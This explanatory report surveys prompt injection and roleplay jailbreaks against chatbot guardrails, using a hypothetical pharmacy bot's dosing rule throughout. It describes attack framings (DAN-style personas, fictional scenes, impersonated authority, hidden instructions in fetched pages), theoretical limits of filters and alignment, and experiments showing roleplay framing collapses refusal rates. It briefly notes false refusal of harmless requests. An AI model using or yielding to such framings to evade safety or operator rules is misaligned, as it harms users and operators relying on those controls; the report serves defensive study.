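# Prompt injection and roleplay attacks on chatbot guardrails and compliance controls

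## What chatbot guardrails are and how users try to get past them

Current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a chatbot from producing forbidden output. A guardrail that exists to meet a legal or regulatory duty is a compliance control. Some guardrails come from the developer, the company that trains the model, and mostly concern safety, such as refusing to help make weapons. Others come from the operator, the business that offers the chatbot to its users. The operator may be the developer itself, as when OpenAI runs ChatGPT, or a business such as a shop or bank that rents access to someone else's model. The operator writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types.

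Even a simple chatbot can be subject to quite different kinds of rules. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts one on its website. The bot is allowed to give opening hours, check stock and explain the contents of a medicine's leaflet. Its system prompt instructs it not to tell any individual customer how much of a medicine to take, and to pass such questions to a pharmacist.

| Rule | Who sets it | Kind of rule |
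|---|---|---|
| No help for someone who wants to poison another person | Developer, through training | Safety guardrail |
| No individual dosing advice; refer the customer to a pharmacist | Pharmacy, in the system prompt | Compliance control where the law reserves such advice for licensed staff; also a safety guardrail |
| Point a customer in crisis to a helpline | Developer and pharmacy | Safety guardrail; compliance control where the law requires the referral |
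| No promotion of rival pharmacies | Pharmacy, in the system prompt | Commercial guardrail |

The dosing rule can fail in two ways. It fails as a safety guardrail when the bot states a wrong dose and somebody takes it. This can happen without an attacker. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists incorrect medication dosages among the ordinary mistakes a model may make. The rule fails as a compliance control whenever the bot gives dosing advice, even if the dose is right. A customer who talks the bot into giving that advice need not be malicious, and may be a parent who keeps asking because their child has a fever at midnight.

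### One stream of text

Pushing can work because the model processes the pharmacy's instructions with the same mechanism as any other text. The pharmacy's software joins the system prompt, the customer's messages, the bot's earlier replies and any leaflet it has fetched into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Markers called role tags show where each part came from. The model then predicts the next token from everything before it.

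Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between data and instructions. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for telling the two apart. Role labels and delimiters help in practice, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), but they don't create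 a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that models of the present design cannot perfectly prevent confusion between instructions and data.

Developers train models to respect role tags, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes an experiment in which writing style overrode the tags. Working with several models, the researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the tag's effect. The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The probes identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of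 85%. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text.

That case study used one fairly small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. They also found that this confusion predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. The risk for the pharmacy is that its chatbot may treat a paragraph in a fetched document as an instruction from the pharmacy just because it is written like one.

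### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, could be asked to translate a sentence and would instead obey an order inside it. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, traced the weakness to developers pasting a customer's text onto the end of their own instructions. A Twitter user had already used the phrase that May, and in the same month Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection". Within days of Willison's post, Twitter users had made a recruitment startup's bot reveal its instructions.

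Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a document or web page, as when a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application. At the pharmacy, a direct injection would come through the chat window, while an indirect one might be hidden in a web page about a medicine that the bot looks up for an innocent customer.

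A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its safety rules. The word comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. In the best-known early chatbot example, users asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character supposedly free of all rules. The persona became familiar enough that Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) as a training example of a request their model should refuse.

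Writers disagree about how prompt injection and jailbreaking relate. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, under which injection attacks an application that mixes trusted with untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself. Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* of having always considered jailbreaking a subset of injection, and of giving up that view after an online exchange with Willison and others. *AI Insights*, which is British government guidance, also distinguishes the two. Ye and colleagues count jailbreaks that impersonate a more trusted source as injections, and note that jailbreaking is the broader category in chat. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry in the attack catalogue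 of MITRE, an American research organisation, is broader still and also covers tampering with the model's weights.

In this report the terms overlap, because "prompt injection" describes a means and "jailbreak" describes a result. A document that makes the pharmacy's bot advertise a rival is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the bot has broken no safety rule. Persuading a model with no system prompt to explain how to make a poison is a jailbreak without injection. An injected instruction that extracts the poison recipe is both. The dosing rule is harder to classify because it is both the operator's rule and a safety rule, so a customer who overrides it with new instructions has arguably committed both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

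### The framings people use

Roleplay framing presents a forbidden request as fiction, as a character's speech or as a role for the model to take on. *AI Insights* lists it among the first things attackers try. It is one family of techniques in a larger set that Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Guarding the Guardrails* from earlier classifications and their own exercise. They gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack a small Italian language model and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations, which each contained about three adversarial messages. An exercise with students and one small model can't show how common each technique is in real attacks, but it provides useful terms for describing them.

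The first of their seven families covers impersonation and fictional scenarios. In role play, the model acts a part. In fictional framing, the request sits inside a story or a joke, and in benign context, the user presents it as something like academic research. A customer of the pharmacy might ask for a scene in which a pharmacist advises a patient who happens to share the customer's age, weight and illness. The second family, privilege escalation, means claiming authority one doesn't have, for example by posing as the pharmacy's own technician. The third, persuasion, includes appeals to logic, expert authority, emotion and urgency, as well as plain repetition. The feverish child's parent and the attacker may type much the same words when they try to persuade the chatbot.

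The remaining families are cognitive overload (burying the request under distracting or complicated tasks), obfuscation (disguising the request's spelling or wording), goal-conflicting attacks and data poisoning. People combine families freely. For example, people using DAN gave the chatbot a role to play and also told it that the rules no longer applied.

### Four layers of protection

The innermost layer is refusal training. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on sample answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. This teaches the model to refuse, or decline, some requests. The layer works on the whole conversation and needs nothing from the operator. Because it is the same for every operator, it does little to enforce the pharmacy's dosing rule. A general-purpose assistant would normally try to answer an ordinary question about a dose,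 since the request is not harmful.

Refusal training matters when a customer asks a chatbot how to poison a relative. The case is harder when the customer presents the same question as part of a detective novel, because a model that turned away all crime writers would refuse legitimate requests, an error called false refusal. Developers also cannot train a model for every disguise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that no training process covers the full range of real situations, and that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for unintended reasons.

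The second layer trains the model to rank instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave the operator's system prompt no more priority than a stranger's text. They started with rules an operator might write, such as "never give legal advice", which is similar to the pharmacy's rule. They generated messages that tried to trick the model into breaking each rule, then trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the trick, or to refuse where no other answer was possible. They also trained it to follow harmless requests, such as a customer asking for answers in Spanish, so that it would not ignore users altogether.

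OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks messages from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user, and tool. "System" means OpenAI's own messages and "developer" means the business building on the model, so the pharmacy's system prompt holds the second rank despite its name. Fetched documents fall under "tool" and rank last. The *Model Spec* places "root" rules, which no message can override, above all four.

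Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the principle exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting down from the most trusted. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower-ranking instruction applies only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranking one. If a higher-ranking instruction forbids personal dosing advice, a request to reply in Spanish still applies, but a request for a personal dose does not, because the model can't fulfill it without giving that advice.

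The formula takes the sets as given, so it doesn't settle whether the pharmacy allows the pharmacist's scene, in which a character tells a patient the dose. The model has to decide that when it replies. The *Model Spec* directs it to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and to resist attempts to confuse it into playing another persona. On that reading, the scene is dosing advice presented as fiction. An order hidden in a web page should be easier to handle, because fetched text has no authority unless a higher-ranking source grants it some. But the model must first recognize the text as fetched, and the results of Ye and colleagues cast doubt on that step. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that recent evaluations have found the ranking brittle.

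The third layer consists of safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs and can block them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains its classifiers on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Its first version checked prompts and replies separately, so a reply in coded language could look harmless without the prompt that set up the code. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore switched to a classifier that checks the prompt first, then uses it as context to check the reply as the model generates it. To save money, they use a cheap probe of the model's internal activations to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the stronger check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing cost at about 1%.

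These classifiers guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would not block the pharmacist's scene or an injected order to state a dose. The pharmacy would need a classifier with its own list of rules, and it would have to see both sides of the conversation, because a reply such as "One tablet twice a day" may be a quotation from a leaflet or advice to a particular patient.

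The outermost layer is ordinary software around the model. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes one such toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, which lets an operator program limits on a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model. David C recommends putting most of the effort into fixed safeguards at this layer that constrain what the system can do, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) likewise recommends placing policy checks outside the model. This is the strongest of the four layers against harmful actions. If the pharmacy's bot has no access to prescription records, no hidden instruction can make it alter one.

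Dosing advice, however, consists of words, which fixed rules judge poorly. A filter that blocks every number followed by "mg" would also block the leaflet, and would miss a dose that the kindly pharmacist spells out in words. David C is also wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. The pharmacy could have its software recognise dosing questions and answer them with a fixed referral, but this works only if the software recognises the question inside the story. Or it could allow the bot to reply only with passages that its pharmacists have approved in advance. Then neither a story nor a planted instruction could produce a dose that no pharmacist had approved, but customers would lose most of the free conversation that was presumably the pharmacy's reason for using a language model.

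## Theoretical arguments about whether a guardrail can be complete

A chatbot that can only repeat passages approved by pharmacists will never invent a dose. It is much less clear whether a chatbot that converses freely can have a complete guardrail, meaning one that no input gets past. Several groups have offered proofs that it can't. How much these proofs matter depends on their assumptions, some of which are far from everyday conditions. The explanation of jailbreaks that later writers most often start from is a hypothesis about training, not a proof.

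### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One, called competing objectives, arises because developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing very improbable text. Wei and colleagues note that a standard training method builds this conflict into its formula, which rewards the answers people prefer but penalises the model for moving too far from the original text predictor.

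The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read from a large and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller one, so it will understand some inputs, such as text in an unusual encoding, well enough to answer them without having learned to refuse them. A customer who asks the pharmacy's bot for a scene with a talkative pharmacist may benefit from both weaknesses, because the model has had a lot of training in writing requested scenes and perhaps very little in refusing to finish one.

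Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The control tests help explain why. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 25% of the requests when instructions restricted how it could word its reply, but to none when those instructions were replaced with their opposites, so their content evidently mattered. GPT-4's greater ability also made it more vulnerable to encoded requests. It gave forbidden answers to 34% of them, compared with 3% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand them.

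Claude v1.3 resisted every roleplay attack in the set, but other methods still succeeded. It also refused a harmless request presented the same way, which looks more like a learned reaction to the format than a judgement about harm.

All this is consistent with the hypothesis but does not establish it. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how the companies had trained their models, and they claim only indirect confirmation. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described their account as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually, as validation of mismatched generalisation. That inference is not conclusive, because a combined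 attack might also succeed by intensifying the conflict between objectives.

If the hypothesis is right, larger models and more data alone will not close the gaps. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call safety-capability parity.

### The chatbot as a mixture of characters

Another argument comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which compares a polite chatbot to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part. Their example is the game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a language model only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of character.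 The opening instructions make a helpful assistant the most likely part, but the conversation can make another part more likely.

On this view, a model has no real personality for a jailbreak to uncover. Shanahan and colleagues were describing models before safety training, but trained models also drift from their default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that coding and how-to questions keep a model in that persona, while emotionally charged disclosures reliably move it away.

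Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn a similar picture into a theorem. They write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

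odds of bad to good after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose the bad component is a pharmacist who hands out personal doses, and its initial probability is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. A customer writes a scene in which each sentence is four times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. Five sentences multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, making them 1,024 to 999, which is about even. After ten sentences, the odds exceed 1,000 to 1 in favor of the bad component.

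Suppose the developer trains harder and cuts the starting weight to 1 in a million. This improves the model's ordinary behaviour a thousandfold, but the customer needs only five more sentences, ten in total, to reach even odds.

The theorem gives this in general form. Let every sentence have a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and suppose the bad component's expected score never rises above some negative number γ. Let β be the least amount by which, on average, each further sentence drawn from the bad component favours that component, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt of length

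(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. In the pharmacy example β is log 4, and with ε at 0.1 the formula gives about eight sentences. That is more than five because it asks for behaviour close to that of the bad component, where the earlier calculation asked only for even odds.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common protections. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the required attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them. Generating several replies and showing only the best lengthens the required attack by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of replies. In the example, the attacker would need two extra sentences if the best of 16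 replies were chosen.

Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a stand-in to behave badly and fed its text to Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that β was five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the same model before that training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to trigger.

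Any distribution can be split into two parts, so splitting P does not restrict the theorem. The more demanding assumptions are that the bad component stays bad in every context and remains distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer. A model that could go along with a dark story for pages, then refuse when the story turned into a real request, would not satisfy these assumptions. The theorem also does not apply if training removes a behaviour altogether, so that α is zero.

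Another difficulty with the pharmacy example is that it treats the customer's sentences as evidence about the bot's character. A model that reliably kept track of who wrote what could treat them as evidence about the customer instead, and the ratio for each sentence would stay near one. Ye and colleagues' findings on writing style and role tags suggest that current models don't keep track that reliably.

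Later experiments support the Bayesian part of the account, with corrections. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after its chat training. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not reduce how readily the model picked up that behaviour from examples in the prompt. This is expected if training mainly changes α. It does not support the conjecture about β, although the two research groups measured somewhat different things. In tests on small artificial models, the Bayesian curve fitted the observed data about as well as other curves did, but it better predicted the later part of a curve from its beginning.

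Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave the same kind of model up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. Its behaviour changed slowly at first and then abruptly around even odds. On held-out data, their Bayesian formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. Each new example counted for less than the one before, because the evidence grew as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below one. If that exponent were one half, for example, the pharmacy's customer would need 25 sentences to reach even odds.

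### Filters that judge meaning

An operator who distrusts a model's training can put a filter around the model. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can reliably enforce a rule about meaning. Some of their case rests on Rice's theorem (1953), according to which no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. So no filter can pick out every harmful program a chatbot might write. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, but the long struggle to detect malicious software suggests that the practical problem is hard too.

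They also prove that a filter that sees only the model's output must, under two assumptions, allow everything or nothing. The assumptions are that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter cannot know which codes the user can read. Any innocent-looking reply might then be a forbidden one in code. This proves less than it seems to, since a reply counts as suspect merely because some code could connect it to a forbidden one. The result also does not apply to a filter that reads the prompt along with the reply, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

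The argument from harmless parts is more troubling for compliance controls. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can combine permissible answers from separate conversations into something impermissible. At the pharmacy, a parent might ask the bot for the leaflet's dose per kilogram, which it is allowed to quote, and then ask it in a new conversation to multiply two numbers. The parent now has a personal dose, although neither conversation contained personal dosing advice. A filter that examines one conversation at a time could prevent this only by blocking harmless requests such as multiplication, which would be unreasonable.

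To assemble the pieces, however, the user has to know which ones to ask for and how they fit together, and someone who knows that may not need the chatbot much. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the danger needs assessing case by case. Arguably, it isn't clear that the pharmacy has broken its rule, since the parent did the last step.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. This is the normal case, since an operator with a filter as capable as the model could use it in place of the model, and would then need a way to keep the filter itself safe. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter substantially faster than the model can tell apart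 from the innocent ones. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a known, long time to solve.

Their theorem about outputs covers even filters that run for longer than the model, but it assumes that the filter cannot evaluate the standard of harm. They note that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, which is much harder to recognise as harmful than a sentence telling a named child how many tablets to take.

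Both theorems prove only that certain models exist. Ball and colleagues show that some models defeat all such filters, but not that Claude or GPT does, and they concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They respond that contrived weaknesses often become real, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning, but it does not show how well filters work on the models now in use. The results also cover only filters without access to the model's internals, so they do not apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads internal activations.

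Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove with computer-checked mathematics that a rewriter cannot have all of the following properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every result strictly safe.

Prompts can be pictured as points in an unbroken space with safe and unsafe regions. The rewriter leaves every safe point unchanged. Because the rewriter is continuous, it must also leave unchanged the points on the edge that safe points approach, and these are not strictly safe.

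A prompt exactly on the edge is only borderline, though. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get past the rewriter, Bhatt and colleagues must assume that danger rises steeply beyond the edge. For a finite list of prompts, they show only that a complete rewriter must turn some different prompts into the same one. That would presumably be acceptable to an operator who replaces all poison requests with a single harmless question. Bhatt and colleagues exclude safety training, output filters and classifiers that reject prompts, so the theorem does not apply to most of the pharmacy's options.

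### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar conclusion because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. A database carries out instructions but only stores or uses data, so programmers can put a barrier between the two. A language model processes both in the same way, so programmers have nowhere to put that barrier. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

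David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults. Businesses are now building language models into their products in much the same way, with no comparable fix in prospect.

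*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* gives part of this argument a mathematical form. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Any overlap means some error. At the input, overlap is certain, because a word such as "you" has the same representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where context has altered the representations, the paper assumes overlap without proving it. Nor does the formula make the error large: a TV of 0.9 gives 5%, and a TV of 0.999 gives 0.05%.

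The paper prefers a comparison with the buffer overflow, an attack in which data written into a computer's memory ends up running as code. Engineers contained that problem over roughly three decades with many partial defences, some in hardware, which is a more hopeful precedent than David C's account might suggest. The proof does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which software outside the model decides what the model may do.

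### What worst-case results leave out

All these theorems concern whether a guardrail can be perfect. By that standard, a guardrail that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten million are equally incomplete, though the difference matters a great deal to an operator. Wolf and colleagues come closest to measuring how hard an attack is, but their formula gives the length of the prompt, not the effort needed to produce it. Their proof draws the prompt from the bad component, which an attacker cannot access directly, and although their stand-in worked on one open model, it took some technical skill to make. Only tests can show how much work real classifiers add.

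The theorems also mostly leave out what happens to an attacker who fails. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the operator closes an account after ten detected failures. One account then gives the attacker about a 1% chance, and a 63% chance requires 1,000 attempts, or about 100 accounts. Closing accounts does not make the guardrail complete, but it could make the attack not worth the trouble. Glukhov and colleagues recommend monitoring users for this sort of reason, and David C observes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so logs of failed attempts may give early warning.

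A tricked model does not necessarily do much damage. David C endorses a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. For example, a pharmacy's bot should not be able to cancel a customer's order while it is reading a stranger's web page.

For the dosing rule, Glukhov and colleagues' proposal to borrow access controls from computer security is more useful. The pharmacy could offer dosing answers to its own pharmacists behind a login and give everyone else a more restricted bot. A user might still get the public bot to name a dose. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

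## Laboratory experiments on roleplay and fictional framing

Proofs about what is possible don't establish how often a fictional scene will get a forbidden answer out of a real model. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this on open models, which anyone can download and run, so they could break roleplay prompts into parts and measure what each part changed inside the model.

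### Refusal with and without a story

The researchers used four fairly small models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-2-9B from Google, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B from Alibaba. The harmful requests came from two public collections, 520 from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. Each model received every request first without framing and then in each of four roleplay framings: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. The framings did not disguise the request. For each harmful request, the researchers also wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammar and type of output, to distinguish reactions to harm from reactions to subject matter.

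Without a framing, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the collection. With a framing, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%. Qwen3 refused 99.4% of the plain AdvBench requests but none of the framed ones. The historical case study was the least effective framing on the other three models, which still refused no more than 21% of the requests that used it.

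The lowest figure in the first range, Gemma's 52.7% refusal rate on plain AdvBench requests, is probably too low. It came from a simple program that counted refusals for three of the models by looking for typical phrases. When a language model graded new answers to about half of those requests, the figure was 98.8%. That grader also judged whether an answer gave real help towards a harmful goal, since a model can fail to refuse and still supply nothing useful. Plain requests got such help between 0% and 35.4% of the time, compared with between 67.9% and 97.3% for framed ones.

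Another flaw in the original comparison is that plain requests came with a one-line system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, while framed requests came without it. Gemma was the only exception, because its format has no place for a system message. The missing message can't explain much of the fall in refusals, however, because in a second experiment that kept the system message constant, the average refusal rate across three models still dropped from 78.0% to 4.4%.

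### What each part of a framing contributes

In that second experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each framing into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. In the pharmacy example, the persona would be the talkative pharmacist, the scenario the consultation, and the closing instructions whatever the customer adds about how to write the scene. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, with each present or absent, on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. This factorial design lets researchers measure each part's effect alone and see whether it depends on the other parts.

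The averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 were as follows. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful help.

| Parts present | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
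| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part has little effect on its own. Adding a scenario to a bare request increases harmful help by 5.4 percentage points, but adding one to a request that already has closing instructions increases it by 39.4 points (38.4 with Qwen3 included). Across the four models, adding closing instructions to a scenario increases harmful help by 53.7 points, and adding a persona to the two together increases it by a further 12.4 points. A developer who tested each part separately would therefore judge the model to be much safer than it is.

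Closing instructions increase the scenario's effect by 35.0 points when the prompt has no persona, but reduce it by 9.2 points when there is a persona. This is probably because any two of the three parts already elicit many of the answers, leaving less for the third to add.

These figures depend heavily on the grader, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain and counted 8,001 of those as harmful help. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects assuming the least favourable outcome for every uncertain answer and every answer in the "neither" group. Adding the scenario to closing instructions would still raise harmful help by 9.9 points, and adding closing instructions to a scenario would raise it by 17.9, but the persona might reduce it.

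The results for the harmless partner requests are another reason for caution. In a related test with two of the framings, the grader found harmful help in 32% to 43% of the unedited answers, depending on the model, when harmless requests were surrounded by a scenario and closing instructions. Stories about attacks and threats may draw out harmful material whatever the user asks. The grader may also be overcounting, or some of the partner requests may not be harmless, since nobody has independently checked them.

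### Telling harm apart without refusing

It would be natural to suppose that the story hides the harm from the model. The internal measurements suggest otherwise.

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network revises. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged these lists over the harmful requests and over their harmless partners, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured it over the words of the request, and again over the few marker tokens that open the model's reply, which are the last tokens the model processes before it starts generating text.

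Let r be this difference for plain requests and δ the difference for framed ones. The score is

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where ⟨δ, r⟩ is the inner product of the two and ‖r‖ is the length of r. A score of 1 means that the framed requests differ from their harmless partners as strongly along the direction r as the plain ones did. A score of 0 means that nothing of the difference remains along that direction.

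The score is the length of δ divided by the length of r, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In Llama's later layers, δ was 99% as long as r over the words of AdvBench requests, and the cosine was 0.81, so the score was about 0.80. At the start of the answer, δ was only 29% as long as r and the cosine was 0.47, so the score was about 0.14.

The other models gave similar results. For AdvBench requests that Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused when plain but not when framed, the score was between 0.75 and 0.80 over the request and between 0.09 and 0.14 at the start of the answer. For requests that the models refused despite the framing, the score at the start of the answer was between 0.26 and 0.30. HarmBench showed the same pattern with somewhat higher scores. In Qwen3 the score fell to 0.07, but Qwen3 never refused a framed request, so there were no refusals to compare this with.

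These models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after a request cannot affect the numbers computed for it, only those computed afterwards. This accounts for part of the signal's drop between the request and the start of the answer, and makes its survival over the request less surprising. The processing order does not explain why, at the start of the answer, the signal is weaker for requests the model answers than for those it refuses. That difference remained when the researchers used a common reference direction and left out framings with very few refusals.

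They then tested whether the faded signal affects refusal by restoring it. Adding the missing difference at a single layer, with the prompt unchanged, made Llama refuse every affected request under all four framings. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best settings restored refusal in 71% to 100% of cases. Results for Qwen3 varied widely, with refusal rising by 99.2 percentage points for the security exercise but only 0.2 for the military briefing. Removing the signal from plain requests had the opposite effect, and in the most extreme case the model stopped refusing 96.8% of the requests it had refused before. All these figures are the best results from a search over many settings, tested on the same requests the researchers had used to calculate the signal. They show that the signal influences refusal but probably exaggerate how much.

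A stricter test used settings fixed in advance and 258 held-out requests, although most of these had appeared in earlier analyses. The researchers shifted each model's state towards its average state without the scenario. This reduced harmful help by 54.5 percentage points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but by only 13.2 in Qwen3. The same edit raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, which ended up refusing almost nine in ten, so the edit is useful for studying refusal but not as a guardrail.

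In Llama, much of the scenario's effect depended on three attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful help by 56.2 points. The heads' function is still unclear. They seemed to respond to whether the prompt told the model to act something out or to analyse it, but rewording the instruction to analyse also changed the results.

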